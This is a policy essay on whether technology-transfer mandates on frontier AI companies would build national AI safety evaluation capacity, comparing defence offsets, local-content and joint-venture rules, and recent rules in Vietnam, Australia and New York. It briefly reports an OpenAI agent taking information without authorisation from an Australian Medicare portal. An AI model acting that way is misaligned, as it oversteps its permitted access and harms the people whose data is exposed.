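# Technology-Transfer Mandates on Frontier AI Companies: Do They Build Local Safety Capacity or Backfire?

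## The mandates and the capacity they are meant to build

A technology-transfer mandate is a rule that makes a foreign company share knowledge, fund research or train people in the host country as a condition of selling there, investing there or winning a contract. Governments have attached such conditions to arms purchases and car factories for decades. A government could similarly require frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, to help with safety in return for access to its market. The help might be money for local research, posts for local staff or shared tools for testing models. Most countries host no frontier AI company, so the idea has some appeal for them. But the companies could spend what the rule requires and still leave the country with nobody who can test a model.

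### Why a country might want its own evaluators

Evaluation means structured testing of an AI model for dangerous capabilities, unsafe behaviour and weak safeguards. The companies do much of this testing themselves. Some governments have also set up AI safety or security institutes, which are public bodies that test advanced models and research testing methods. A country without such an institute depends on the information others choose to share.

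Australia experienced that dependence in 2026. On June 18 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on computers by itself, took information without authorisation from a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's universal healthcare system. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Australia to launch AI safety regulator* that OpenAI told the government only in September, and later apologised for the breach and its slow response. The episode only partly supports the case for local evaluators. Testers in Canberra might not have caught the tendency beforehand, and spotting an intruder on a web portal is ordinary security work. Local experts would more clearly have helped afterwards, when the government had to judge OpenAI's account of what had happened.

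Britain offers a different reason to build such capacity. Its AI Security Institute evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in April 2026 and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses. *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (Reuters, 2026) quoted Technology Secretary Liz Kendall as saying that many other countries wanted to learn from the institute's work. But a country that can borrow British findings has less need to produce its own, at least until it cares about something British testers have no reason to check, such as how a model behaves in that country's language.

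Simon Kriss, chief executive of Sovereign Australia AI, doubts that testing alone gets a country very far. He told Lee (2026), in *Australia puts tech giants on notice with tough new AI rules*, that the new Australian AI Safety Institute could become "a toothless tiger" if Australia buys all its AI from overseas. Kriss has an interest in this argument because his company is building an Australian language model. Still, a test result is of little use to a government that cannot act on it, so any definition of capacity should include the ability to act.

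### Four kinds of mandate

The existing mandates fall into four main kinds. An offset requires a foreign arms seller to return part of the contract's value to the buyer's economy through purchases, investment or technology. A local-content requirement sets the share of a product's value, parts or labour that must come from the host country. A joint-venture requirement allows a foreign company to produce locally only in partnership with a domestic one. A research-spending obligation makes a company spend a set share of its revenue or purchases on research in the host country. In investment treaties, conditions that a state places on an investor are called "performance requirements". Local-content requirements do not directly mandate technology transfer, but they count as one of the four kinds because governments have hoped that making parts locally would also transfer know-how.

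Five questions make the four comparable. The answers below describe the usual form of each; individual countries vary a lot.

| | Who bears the duty | What triggers it | What counts towards it | Who checks | What failure costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | Foreign arms seller | A defence contract, usually above a set value | Local purchases, investment, technology, training | Defence ministry or a special offset agency | Contract penalties, a worse position in later tenders |
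| Local-content requirement | Manufacturer or project developer | Producing locally, bidding, or claiming a tax or tariff benefit | Local parts, labour or services, as a share of value | Industry ministry, customs or tax office | Loss of the benefit or the bid |
| Joint-venture requirement | Foreign company that wants to produce locally | The application to invest | A partnership with a domestic firm, often with a cap on the foreign share | Authority that approves investments | No permission to produce |
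| Research-spending obligation | Company in a licensed or subsidised sector | Earning revenue or making purchases there | Research spending of the kinds that the rule lists | Sector regulator or ministry, through accounts and project reports | Payment of the shortfall, fines, loss of the benefit |

The effect of a mandate depends heavily on which spending counts towards it. In offsets, the buyer credits the seller's spending towards the obligation and may apply a multiplier to the kinds of spending it favours. With a multiplier of five, $2 million spent on training engineers discharges $10 million of the obligation. The multiplier encourages the seller to spend on training, but it also reduces the amount the seller has to spend.

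AI companies fit this scheme awkwardly in two ways. First, an arms seller signs a contract with the state, and a carmaker needs a factory or at least customs clearance, so officials have a chance to refuse. A frontier AI company can sell access to a model over the internet from abroad, with no local office. The mandate would need a different trigger, perhaps an operating licence, a government purchase or the building of a data centre. Second, compliance is harder to check. An official can count car parts, but judging safety research takes people who understand AI evaluation, and those are the people the mandate is supposed to produce.

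### What local safety capacity consists of

Local safety capacity is a country's own ability to evaluate AI models and act on the results. It has four measurable parts: people, computing power, model access and a lasting institution.

The useful measure of staff capacity is how many people can design and run an evaluation without help from the company whose model they are testing. In many places the number is close to zero. Chowdhury and Das (2026), in *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce*, describe Bangladesh, where both worked as civil servants. Bangladesh's new AI policy proposes seven regulatory bodies. The planned National Data Governance Authority will probably start with about a dozen officials on loan from the government's information technology division, most of them with no background in machine learning.

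Computing power means processor time that the evaluators control. They need little of it to test a model that runs on the company's servers, but far more to study open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, or to try out new testing methods on a large scale.

Model access comes in grades. At the lowest, evaluators use the public product like any other customer. At higher grades, they may get the model weeks before release, a version without its safeguards, or the weights, the numerical parameters a model acquires in training. Access can be measured by its grade and by how many days before release it begins. Of the four parts, access is where a mandate can help most, at least in principle, because a government can hire people and rent chips with its own money, but only the company can provide access to its unreleased model.

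The last part is an institution with a budget that outlives a single project and the legal power to act on what it finds. Chowdhury and Das give discouraging examples. Neither the Responsible AI Office promised in Ghana's 2023 strategy nor the ethics council in Indonesia's 2020 strategy exists. Rwanda estimated that its national policy would cost US$76.5 million over five years but had raised only US$1.2 million, about 1.6 per cent, as of 2023. The European Union has an AI Office of around 140 staff, but only eight of its 27 member states had formally designated their national enforcement bodies by the August 2025 deadline. These are bodies for governing AI in general, and a laboratory for testing frontier models would presumably be harder to staff than an ethics council.

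Outside money does not reliably build domestic capacity. Velasco, Adan and colleagues (2026), in *Financing the AI Triad*, warn that large funding commitments from governments and technology firms may deepen inequality between countries instead of leaving lasting domestic capacity, because governance is unclear and coordination is poor. Company money also creates a conflict of interest. Chowdhury and Das point to Nigeria, where Google committed US$2.1 million to the development of the 2025 national AI strategy. The strategy drew on a Google report that recommended putting cloud services, which Google sells, first. An institute that depends on payments from the companies it tests would have a more serious conflict of interest.

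Four more terms help in judging whether a mandate has added anything to these parts.

Additionality is the share of the mandated activity that would not have happened without the mandate. If a company already employs thirty safety researchers in a country and reports the same thirty under a new rule, additionality is zero. AI companies sometimes cooperate without a mandate. In October 2026, Anthropic signed a memorandum of understanding with Singapore's digital ministry. Koh (2026), in *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*, reported that the company pledged to hold technical exchanges with the government on evaluating its models, along with cooperation on capability building. A Singaporean mandate for those exchanges would have added little. Anthropic was also opening an office in Singapore that day, and countries where it is not doing so may get no such offer.

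Spillover is knowledge that reaches others without a sale, for example when an engineer leaves a company's testing team for a job at the national institute. Absorptive capacity is the existing skill that lets an organisation learn from outside knowledge. A ministry where nobody can read code, for example, gains nothing from donated evaluation software.

Token compliance meets the letter of an obligation but adds little of the capacity the rule was meant to build. For example, a company might enrol a thousand officials in a one-hour online course and report a thousand people trained. The course could still pass an audit that checks only for additionality, meaning whether the activity would have happened without the mandate.

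### The nearest rules now in force

No government appears to require AI companies to fund safety research on its territory. English-language searches found no such rule, though they did not check each country individually. Brazil's data-centre regime, which pairs tax relief with local research spending, has no safety purpose.

The nearest binding duty to pay is in New York, in the country that hosts most of the frontier companies. The state's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that these large developers must file a disclosure statement and pay a proportionate share of the programme's running costs before they can build, release or run a frontier model in the state.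 A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day plus the share it owes. The governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Act is structured like a mandate, with payment in return for permission to operate, but the money runs an oversight office inside the state's Department of Financial Services and none of it goes to research. A bill in the US Congress would place an excise tax on tokens, the units of text that AI models process. Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026) lists housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care as the uses for the money.

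**Vietnam.** In February 2026 the Ministry of Science and Technology opened a consultation on a decree that would have imposed a broader duty on foreign AI providers, in the form of a local-operations requirement. The prime minister signed the final text, Decree 142, on April 30 without those provisions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines concerning local operations requirement in decree implementing Law on Artificial Intelligence*.

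Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 1, 2026, still contains a narrower duty (*Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence*, translated by the government's news service, VGP, 2026). Under Article 14, a foreign provider of a high-risk system must have a legal point of contact in Vietnam. If the system also needs mandatory certification before use, the provider must have a commercial presence or an authorised representative there. The law firm Tilleke & Gibbins, in *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026), noted that the decree left unclear how this applies to services sold across the border.

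The government's list of high-risk systems, effective August 15, 2026, answered part of that. MLex's *Vietnam releases official list of high-risk AI systems* (2026) counts 46 systems, of which 31 concern transport and seven concern ethnic affairs and religion. The rest are in education, healthcare, banking and litigation. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) names surgical robots, automated credit approval and highly autonomous driving among the listed systems, but no general-purpose model. Many systems count as high-risk only if nobody meaningfully reviews their output before a decision. The general compliance deadline is March 1, 2027, but existing systems in healthcare, education and finance have until September.

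A frontier company that sells a chatbot in Vietnam would seem to owe very little under these rules. If a local firm builds a credit-approval system on a foreign model and offers it under its own name, the law treats the local firm as the provider. Accountability to the authorities also does not extend to source code, detailed algorithms or parameters, which are the knowledge a transfer mandate would target. The National Artificial Intelligence Development Fund accepts contributions and sponsorship from foreign organisations, but the law sets no levy. The fund's listed priorities are infrastructure, core technology, enterprises and workforce, so safety testing could qualify only under a catch-all clause.

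A provision that requires no technology transfer may be more promising. A registered or recognised body must assess any system that needs mandatory certification before it goes into service, and the law requires these bodies to be independent and technically competent. This creates paid demand for assessors of robots and traffic systems, but not of frontier models.

**Australia.** The Australian rules come closer to a transfer mandate in content but have less force. On March 23, 2026, the government published *Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers*, which sets out five expectations for new or expanded data centres. The fifth, on local capability, applies to providers of large-scale computing, including "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The government expects them to give Australian start-ups, innovative small businesses, researchers and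 non-profits access to computing power on favourable terms. With any major investment, it also expects them to place engineers and researchers in Australia and help build local technical capability.

Australia's data centre expectations specify no number of engineers or volume of computing time, so a provider could meet them with almost any contribution. They are not legally binding, as HWL Ebsworth notes in *Australia's new AI data centre expectations come with a green price tag*. But federal regulators will not prioritise energy-intensive proposals that align poorly with them, which hurts a developer waiting for approval. The expectations apply only to companies that build data centres in Australia, so a company that serves Australian customers from data centres abroad has no duty at all. Safety research does not count towards meeting them, though cheap computing time for researchers might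 reach people who study AI safety, if they apply for it.

After the Medicare breach, the government took a firmer approach. On November 10, 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced legislation to set standards for all frontier AI companies operating in Australia, with a regulator to enforce them. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) lists independent evaluation of models, security controls throughout development and deployment, and rapid notification of incidents. White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, adds risk assessments and continuing disclosure of safety frameworks. Neither list includes payment for Australian research or training for Australian staff. The plan would use an ordinary safety rule to supply model access, the part of capacity that a government cannot buy for itself. Someone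 would still have to carry out the evaluations, and Lee reported in March that the Australian AI Safety Institute has A$29.9 million in funding. The government has yet to detail the penalties for a company that refuses.

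## Three positions on whether mandates work

Australia could try to require frontier AI companies to train the people who will run its planned evaluations. There is no such mandate to study, so the arguments about whether one would work come mostly from older disputes over arms, cars and factories. Some writers argue that mandates build local capacity, some that they backfire, and some that they work only under certain conditions. Few of these writers had AI evaluation in mind, and some of their premises apply to it much better than others.

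### Mandates build capacity

Supporters argue that access to a market is valuable to the seller, so a government should ask for something in return. In September 2020, India's defence ministry dropped its offset requirement for deals between governments and for purchases with a single possible seller. Several retired officers and engineers defended offsets in interviews with Frontline, an Indian news magazine. Air Marshal M. Matheswaran, a former deputy chief of the Integrated Defence Staff, said that no seller wants to part with technology and that offsets are one way to get it. He accepted that sellers raise their prices in return, but thought the extra cost was worth paying if the buyer knows what it wants. P.M. Soundar Rajan, who spent more than 40 years in India's defence research organisation, warned that sellers would dictate terms without offsets. A determined buyer can win large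 promises. Brazil got the Swedish company Saab to agree to a $9 billion industrial package in return for a $4.1 billion order of fighter aircraft.

Bargaining makes most sense for know-how that a country cannot buy. In the World Bank report *Industrial Policy for Development*, Fernandes and Reed (2026) point out that production depends on work practices and specialised suppliers as well as machinery. A domestic firm often has to learn these from an experienced foreign partner. Where nobody will license the technology, they regard trading market access for it as a first-choice policy. The World Bank also notes in its summary that such deals, unlike subsidies, cost the treasury nothing.

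Supporters can add that companies have too little reason to spread what they know. *The New Economics of Industrial Policy* (Juhász, Lane and Rodrik, 2024), a survey of research on how governments promote chosen industries, lists learning externalities among the main reasons for doing so. A company earns nothing from knowledge that spills over to others, so it trains fewer people than would be best for society. Juhász and colleagues favour a subsidy that reflects the value of the spillover, although they allow that many second-best tools could help. Their argument therefore supports paying for the training, but it does not show that the foreign company should pay.

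Learning also takes time, and until beginners have learned, they lose to established firms in open competition. This is the "infant industry" argument for temporary protection. Nagesh Kumar, an economist at a New Delhi research institute, has defended both protection and conditions on foreign investors. Kumar (2003), in *Performance Requirements as Tools of Development Policy*, drew lessons from rich and poor countries for the World Trade Organization's agenda on investment. Kumar and Gallagher (2007), in *Relevance of 'Policy Space' for Development*, added that today's rich countries had themselves used infant-industry protection and performance requirements extensively. Learning can take years. According to Frontline, the Indian manufacturer TAL took five years to reach Boeing's quality standards for aircraft floor beams.

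Developing-country writers on AI share the supporters' worry about dependence. *AI and the Global South* (Danish, 2026), a paper for the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, warns that these countries could end up supplying data and cheap labour while the profits go elsewhere. It mainly recommends public investment in skills, flexible regulation and cooperation between countries. It also suggests that AI companies could share benefits with the places where they build data centres, for example by adding renewable power or heating homes with waste heat, but this is very different from requiring them to train evaluators.

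The spillover argument applies well to evaluation. A tester whom OpenAI trains in Nairobi could go on to test Anthropic's models or publish faults that embarrass OpenAI, so a company has little commercial reason to pay for the training. The argument for protected demand also applies. A new national laboratory would lose most contracts to established testers, and a rule that guaranteed it work would give it time to learn. Fernandes and Reed find that tariffs rarely produce competitive firms, and that American tinplate makers needed 20 years of protection before their prices matched British ones. A public laboratory might do better than the usual infant industry, because the government can remain its customer even if it never matches foreign prices.

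The least certain premise is that governments have leverage. Fernandes and Reed conclude that technology-transfer deals work only in large markets, and that the main risk elsewhere is that foreign companies stay away. Most of the countries that need help with evaluation have small markets. Danish cites a United Nations estimate that only 23 per cent of people in low-income countries use the internet. Danish also counts data as an asset, since AI companies want new and more diverse datasets. But the companies already collect a lot of this data, usually without asking, so a government would have to gain control of the data before bargaining with it. Small countries could also combine their markets. Fernandes and Reed mention regional trade agreements such as MERCOSUR in South America, though their success stories come mostly from single large countries.

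### Mandates backfire

Critics answer that the buyer ends up paying for whatever the seller gives away. Behera's *Defence Offsets* (2015), a study for a defence institute in New Delhi, cites an estimate that administration alone costs the supplier 7 to 10 per cent of the contract's value. In Belgium, offsets raised the price of arms by as much as 20 to 30 per cent. According to Fernandes and Reed, a foreign investor facing a local-content requirement can also recover its costs by asking for tax concessions in exchange, and these may be worth more than the local content.

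Matheswaran agrees about the cost, so the disagreement is over what the money buys. The economists Jurgen Brauer and John Paul Dunne, whom Behera quotes, think it buys very little. They found almost no successful transfer of technology into civilian industry, and only limited transfer into military industry, often over decades and at high cost. By then the leading countries had usually moved on to newer technology. Brauer and Dunne have no obvious commercial stake in the answer, but they judge offsets mainly by net economic benefit, and a country might knowingly overpay to get ten good AI evaluators. Their finding that little technology was transferred at all is the more serious problem for such a country.

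Transfer may be so limited partly because obligations are easy to meet on paper. Behera reports that governments normally give credit for business that would have taken place without the offset. Foreign companies free to choose their own projects tend to pick ones that are cheap for them and of little value to the buyer. India's national auditor concluded in 2012–13 that offset monitoring there had "remained only a paper exercise".

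Companies may also withhold their products or their best technology. Supporters of offsets agree that sellers do not want to share what they know, but see this as a reason to press them. Critics expect a seller under pressure to hand over old technology or leave. Economic models that Fernandes and Reed cite show how a mandate could reduce foreign investment, because a company that must share its intellectual property earns less from investing.

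Finally, the seller's home government may retaliate. The United States, where most frontier AI companies have their headquarters, officially describes offsets as "economically inefficient and trade-distorting", according to Behera, though it allows American companies to agree to them. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) also publishes an annual list of foreign trade barriers. The 2026 edition covers 63 markets, according to *Impact of Reciprocal Trade Agreements Examined in Annual Trade Barrier Report*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In its announcement, USTR (2026) praised President Trump for "using tariffs and brokering deals to open markets abroad". The office was also due to start reviewing its case against China over forced technology transfer in 2026, as lawyers at Wiley noted in *USTR Releases the President's 2026 Trade Policy Agenda*. That case falls under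 Section 301, the part of American trade law that lets the government impose tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices.

Technology companies have already asked Washington to act against rules that resemble an AI mandate. In *Suggested Steps Malaysia Could Take to Address Digital-Related Restrictions*, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade association, asks American officials to press for the withdrawal or revision of a policy in the state of Selangor, which approves data centres only if they pledge to reach 30 per cent local content within three years. The association also wants cloud providers exempted from contributions to a public service fund, and wants any "AI sovereignty" measures to avoid placing onerous burdens on American companies. The National Foreign Trade Council (NFTC, 2025) objected to Brazil's plans to restrict the use of copyrighted works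 in AI training. It also described policy debates in Australia, Canada and Britain as "concerning", although none of them had yet produced a bill.

These organisations all have a stake in the argument. The trade associations speak for companies that would have to pay, and USTR's job is to open foreign markets to American exporters. An opinion piece at Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, complained that USTR lists foreign rules as barriers "simply because Big Tech companies find them objectionable". Those rules include some that make platforms support local news or other local content. The defenders of offsets have interests too. Soundar Rajan's former employer, the defence research organisation, stands to receive the technology. H.S. Shankar, who told Frontline that offsets had brought a lot of technology to Indian firms, runs one of those firms.

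The cost argument is fairly weak for AI evaluation, because training a few dozen evaluators would cost a large developer too little to affect prices much. The argument about paper compliance is much stronger, because few officials could judge the training.

The least certain premise is that a company would withhold its model. Leaving a market means giving up every customer there, and a small laboratory would cost little by comparison. But a company that accepts one country's demand can expect other countries to copy it, so it might still refuse. The size of the demand probably matters too, since a company would have far more reason to leave if a government asked for the weights of its best model. USTR's objection to a rule also does not mean that tariffs will follow, because it lists far more barriers than it punishes.

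### Mandates work under conditions

A third group thinks that both outcomes happen and tries to explain why. Much of the explanation goes back to Cohen and Levinthal (1990), who argued in *Absorptive Capacity* that a firm's absorptive capacity, its ability to recognise the value of outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially, depends largely on what the firm already knows.

The theory starts with how individuals learn. People remember new things by linking them to old ones, so someone who knows a field learns more from the same lesson than a beginner does. Cohen and Levinthal cite an experiment in which students learned the programming language LISP much more effectively if they already knew another language, Pascal. Learners also need intense effort and a lot of practice on related problems. If they stop too early, they carry little over to the next kind of problem.

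An organisation often relies on a few "gatekeepers" who follow outside developments and translate them for their colleagues, but the colleagues need enough background to understand the translation. A ministry that sends one official to a six-month placement at an AI company may get back a well-trained person whose colleagues lack the background to work with them. Learning is also cumulative, so an organisation that fails to invest early may be unable to catch up later.

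Cohen and Levinthal put the idea into a model of a firm's technical knowledge, which in simplified notation reads:

z = M + γ(θS + T)

Here z is the knowledge the firm gains and M is its own research. S is its competitors' research, and θ is the share of it that leaks out. T is knowledge from outside the industry, such as university science. The firm can use only a fraction γ of this outside knowledge, and the fraction grows as the firm does more research of its own. Suppose a mandate requires a company to make 100 units of knowledge available to each of two institutes. The company meets the same obligation to both, but an institute with a γ of 0.5 gains 50 units and one with a γ of 0.05 gains 5.

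The model describes profit-seeking firms, so applying it to a public laboratory is an extension, though its account of learning does not depend on profit. It does not specify how many trained people a country needs to benefit from a company's help. It does suggest that a mandate is more likely to work if the country is already running evaluations, even clumsy ones, when that help arrives.

Several participants in the Indian debate reached a similar view from experience. Soundar Rajan supported offsets, but he said that technology "has to be absorbed" and agreed that Indian institutions had been slow to absorb it. Hindustan Aeronautics, the state aircraft maker, wanted to master a French turbine-blade technology in seven years, but the French engine maker thought it would take 15, and the talks failed.

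Another condition is a narrow target. Air Marshal Ravi Kanth Sharma wanted India to narrow the scope of its offsets rather than abandon them. Air Marshal Subramanyam Sukumar wanted the government to name the technology it needs in the tender documents and admit only bidders that agree to provide it. Behera, who documents the failures of India's offsets at length, also belongs in this camp. He blames design flaws and recommends that India learn from countries such as South Korea, which ranks offsets by value and reserves the right to choose the local partner.

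Governments also need to check results and act on them. Juhász and colleagues argue that a government does not have to pick winners consistently if it can stop supporting losers, which requires clear benchmarks, close monitoring and a way to reverse course. In *Industrial Policy with Conditionalities*, Mazzucato and Rodrik (2023) argue for attaching conditions to public support for companies. Venugopalan, who reviewed a later version of that work alongside the World Bank report, writes that conditions work when they are clear, monitorable and enforced, and fail when the state cannot hold companies to them. These writers mostly discuss subsidies, which a company can lose if it breaks the conditions. A company that only wants to sell a chatbot could leave the market instead of complying.

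The evidence for this position is mixed. Juhász and colleagues find that recent research, which separates cause from coincidence more carefully, is more favourable to industrial policy than older work. But they concentrate on the promotion of young industries, large public research programmes and regional aid, none of which requires foreign companies to teach. Reid, writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, finds that strict conditions such as local manufacture and domestic partners have sometimes succeeded and sometimes led to inefficiency. NEIS Center's *Industrial Policy Conditionality* warns that the good examples all come from East Asia in the 1980s and 1990s, and that policymakers underrate how much depends on technological uncertainty.

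If a mandate fails, its defenders can always find a condition that was missing, so their argument is useful only if they state the conditions in advance. The countries that meet the conditions may also be the ones that need a mandate least. Singapore is a more promising recipient than Bangladesh, which has a dozen borrowed officials, but Singapore has already secured technical exchanges with Anthropic through a voluntary agreement.

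Still, the conditions can be made fairly concrete for AI. The recipient would be a team that already tests open-weight models, which it can do without anyone's permission. The target might be a single skill, such as testing whether safeguards work in the national language. The government could then ask the team to evaluate a model without the company's help and compare its findings with those of an experienced institute that had tested the same model. This would measure what the team can do, which money spent or hours taught would not.

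The least certain premise here is that the target should be narrow. A turbine blade remains useful for decades, but a testing method can become obsolete when the next model arrives, so a government that writes one method into a contract may pay for a skill it no longer needs. Cohen and Levinthal argue that a diverse background is a sturdier basis for learning when it is unclear which knowledge will prove useful. They also think that a single gatekeeper works badly when technology changes fast and unpredictably, and that an organisation should then expose a broad range of its people to outside knowledge. For AI evaluation, it may be better to demand broad training for a whole team, even though that is harder to check.

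### Where the positions part

The three positions lead to different answers on seven questions that evidence could at least partly settle.

1. Do mandates produce substance or paper? Supporters expect companies to hand over useful skills under pressure, while critics expect them to collect credits for whatever is cheapest. The test is what local people can do afterwards, which few governments record.

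2. When local skill grew under a mandate, did the mandate cause it? Kumar and Gallagher point out that rich countries once used such rules, but those countries did many other things at the same time. Even in China, whose joint-venture rules are the best-known success, Fernandes and Reed think the rise of electric cars had little to do with required transfers.

3. How much depends on the recipient? If guaranteed demand is enough to create skill, a country can start from almost nothing. If Cohen and Levinthal are right, it has to spend its own money on people first.

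4. Do spending obligations add research? Total research spending in the country can look the same whether or not the rule caused it.

5. Would a company or its home government refuse? Supporters think that sellers grumble and then comply. Critics expect some to leave, or to ask Washington for help. The answer could easily differ between India and a country of five million people.

6. Is a mandate legal? CCIA holds that Selangor's local-content rule breaches Malaysia's commitments at the World Trade Organization. Fernandes and Reed cite a legal scholar who argues that international law does not generally forbid restrictions on foreign investment. A duty to train evaluators is neither a local-content rule nor an ownership limit, so neither view answers the question directly.

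7. Can a company transfer evaluation skill at all? If people learn it mainly by working with unreleased models and the staff who built them, only the companies can teach it, and a mandate could get a country something it has no other way to obtain. If they can learn it on open-weight models with a good supervisor, the country could hire the supervisor and skip the mandate.

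## Defence offsets and compliance on paper

Arms purchases offer good evidence on the first question, whether mandates produce substantive results or only compliance on paper. Trade agreements exempt most military purchases, and the buyer is a state that can refuse to sign. India's offset programme is large, and its national auditor and two parliamentary committees have examined it.

### India's rules

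India adopted its offset policy in 2005. A foreign company that won a contract worth more than Rs 300 crore (3 billion rupees) had to invest at least 30 per cent of the value in India's defence and aerospace sector (Mathew 2020, *Defence offset policy performance dismal*). The government later raised the threshold to Rs 2,000 crore, or about $230 million (South Asian Herald, *India Plans Technology-Driven Defense Offset Overhaul*). Some sellers accepted a higher rate, as in the French company Dassault Aviation's 2016 sale of 36 Rafale fighters, where offsets came to half the contract value (ThePrint, *CAG report flags vendors' 'dilly-dallying' on offsets deals*).

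The seller chooses an Indian partner and can meet the obligation in several ways. The simplest is to buy goods or services from Indian firms. The seller can also invest in an Indian company, give Indian firms equipment or technology, or provide advanced technology to the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), the government's military research body.

Some of these routes earn extra credit through multipliers. Under the 2013 rules, a deal with a small or medium-sized Indian firm counted double and advanced technology for DRDO counted triple. *Management of Defence Offsets*, Toppo's (2026) summary of a parliamentary report, puts the highest multiplier now at four. When a seller believes it has met part of its obligation, it submits a claim, and government accountants accept or reject it. If the seller falls short, the defence ministry may charge a penalty of 5 per cent of the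 unfulfilled amount.

The ministry has amended the offset rules six times. It told the Standing Committee on Defence that it had refined them based on experience (*Demands for Grants (2026-27)*, 2026). The national auditor thought the repeated changes had created ambiguity and uncertainty for everyone involved.

### The auditor's findings

The Comptroller and Auditor General, India's national auditor, reported on offsets to Parliament in September 2020. The audit covered 46 contracts signed up to March 2018, with obligations of Rs 66,427 crore (about $9 billion, according to Grevatt's *Indian MoD urged to review offset implementation*). Sellers should have discharged Rs 19,223 crore of this by the end of 2018. They had claimed Rs 11,396 crore, 59 per cent of the amount due, and the defence ministry had accepted Rs 5,457 crore of those claims. So after more than a decade, the government had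 confirmed about 28 per cent of the amount due.

That figure probably understates how much business the sellers did. The auditor checked claims worth Rs 2,711 crore under 17 contracts and found that the ministry had accepted only 15 per cent by value. It had rejected the rest for deficiencies such as missing shipping bills, which serve as proof of a transaction. A seller could therefore have bought parts from an Indian factory and still had its claim rejected. Officials were also slow to verify claims. Boeing had claimed 90 per cent of the offsets for its P-8I patrol aircraft, but officials had verified only 6 per cent, according to Raghu (2020), in *Defence Offsets: CAG Review and Govt's Latest Changes*, a column for the weekly newspaper of the Communist Party of India (Marxist).

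But bad paperwork cannot explain the lack of technology, because direct purchases made up 90 per cent of the value that sellers had agreed to deliver. Foreign investment in Indian firms made up 3.5 per cent, and no seller had yet claimed any of it. The auditor did not find "a single case" in which a foreign seller had transferred high technology to Indian industry. Raghu mentions one transfer of manufacturing equipment, for artillery guns, from the Russian state arms exporter Rosoboronexport.

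According to *CAG flags pending defence offset deals* (2020), an Indian Express report, Rosoboronexport owed about $405 million in offsets for 80 Mi-17 helicopters and planned four projects, including two training centres and workshops to overhaul the engines. It was supposed to finish by December 2012 but completed only the purchase of Indian equipment for another aircraft, and the government accepted $2.07 million of the $32 million claimed for it. The training centres, which were still unfinished at the time of the audit, are the closest parallel to an AI mandate because they were meant to teach Indian pilots and ground specialists.

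In the Rafale deal, the sellers proposed in 2015 to meet 30 per cent of their offset obligation by offering high technology to DRDO, which then named six technologies it wanted. Dassault and its missile partner MBDA ruled out five as outside their core competence, by Raghu's account, and by 2020 they had still not confirmed the sixth, help with a fighter engine. DRDO wanted the engine know-how most, but India had placed the obligation on Dassault, and the know-how belonged to its supplier Safran. Safran said it was still willing to share it but had disagreed with DRDO over the price.

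Boeing's sale of C-17 transport aircraft came closer to transferring something substantial. Boeing promised DRDO a wind tunnel and a facility for testing engines at high altitude, together worth $510 million. Both needed American export licences. The licence for the wind tunnel arrived in February 2017, nearly six years after the offset contract. By then Indian industry had become more competent, and DRDO no longer wanted the tunnel.

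Delay would matter even more for AI evaluation, where methods quickly become outdated. DRDO at least had the expertise to recognise that it no longer needed the offer. A ministry with no machine-learning staff might have accepted the equipment and counted it as a success.

### What a seller would rationally do

On a Rs 2,000 crore contract, the smallest the policy now covers, the seller owes 30 per cent, or Rs 600 crore, in offsets.

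| The seller's choice | Spending in India | Credit earned | Likely cost to the seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy from Indian suppliers, with no multiplier | Rs 600 crore | Rs 600 crore | Only the extra cost compared with its usual suppliers |
| Fund technology with a multiplier of four | Rs 150 crore | Rs 600 crore | Up to Rs 150 crore, plus any loss from sharing know-how |
| Do nothing | None | None | A penalty of Rs 30 crore, if the ministry charges it once and collects it |

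An aircraft maker has to buy parts anyway, so if Indian parts cost the same as those from its usual suppliers, meeting the whole obligation through purchases costs it nothing extra. If 5 per cent of the Indian bill is extra cost, it loses Rs 30 crore, the same as the penalty. Funding technology brings it no parts, so even with a multiplier of four it may lose the full Rs 150 crore. Purchases are then cheaper unless more than a quarter of the Indian bill is extra cost. The multiplier would have to be 20 for funding technology to cost as little as the penalty. So it is not surprising that 90 per cent of the obligations took the form of purchases.

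The calculation changes if technology costs the seller much less than its credited value. An old design may earn a large credit even if it is worth nothing to its owner, and a high multiplier would reward the seller for giving it away. Something like this may have happened in India. South Asian Herald reports that several technology proposals to DRDO were unsuitable or involved technology India already had. An AI company could do the same by giving a ministry free access to its commercial model and valuing the gift at list price.

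The size of the penalty depends on how the ministry applies it. If it charged 5 per cent for every year of default, five years of inaction would cost the seller Rs 150 crore, as much as funding the technology. But the ministry has collected little of what it has imposed. It imposed penalties of Rs 660 crore in the six years to 2018 and had recovered Rs 2.97 crore, or 0.45 per cent, by May 2019, according to the auditor's figures in Baruah (2020), *In 6 years, just 0.45% fine recovered from foreign vendors*. The ministry put the recovery at 8.7 per cent. At these rates, the expected cost of a Rs 30 crore penalty is between Rs 0.1 crore and Rs 2.6 crore.

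The auditor blamed the way the contracts were written. The main contract contained no offset clause, so the obligation had "almost become optional" for the seller. In the Mi-17 deal, the ministry could not recover penalties because it had never required a bank guarantee.

The next contract might also matter more to a seller than the fine. Boeing wants to sell India more aircraft, so it would be foolish to ignore an obligation completely just because the penalty is small. This would explain why sellers who faced almost no financial risk still submitted claims for more than half of what was due, but not why they would choose the more expensive way to meet the obligation.

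### Compliance since 2018

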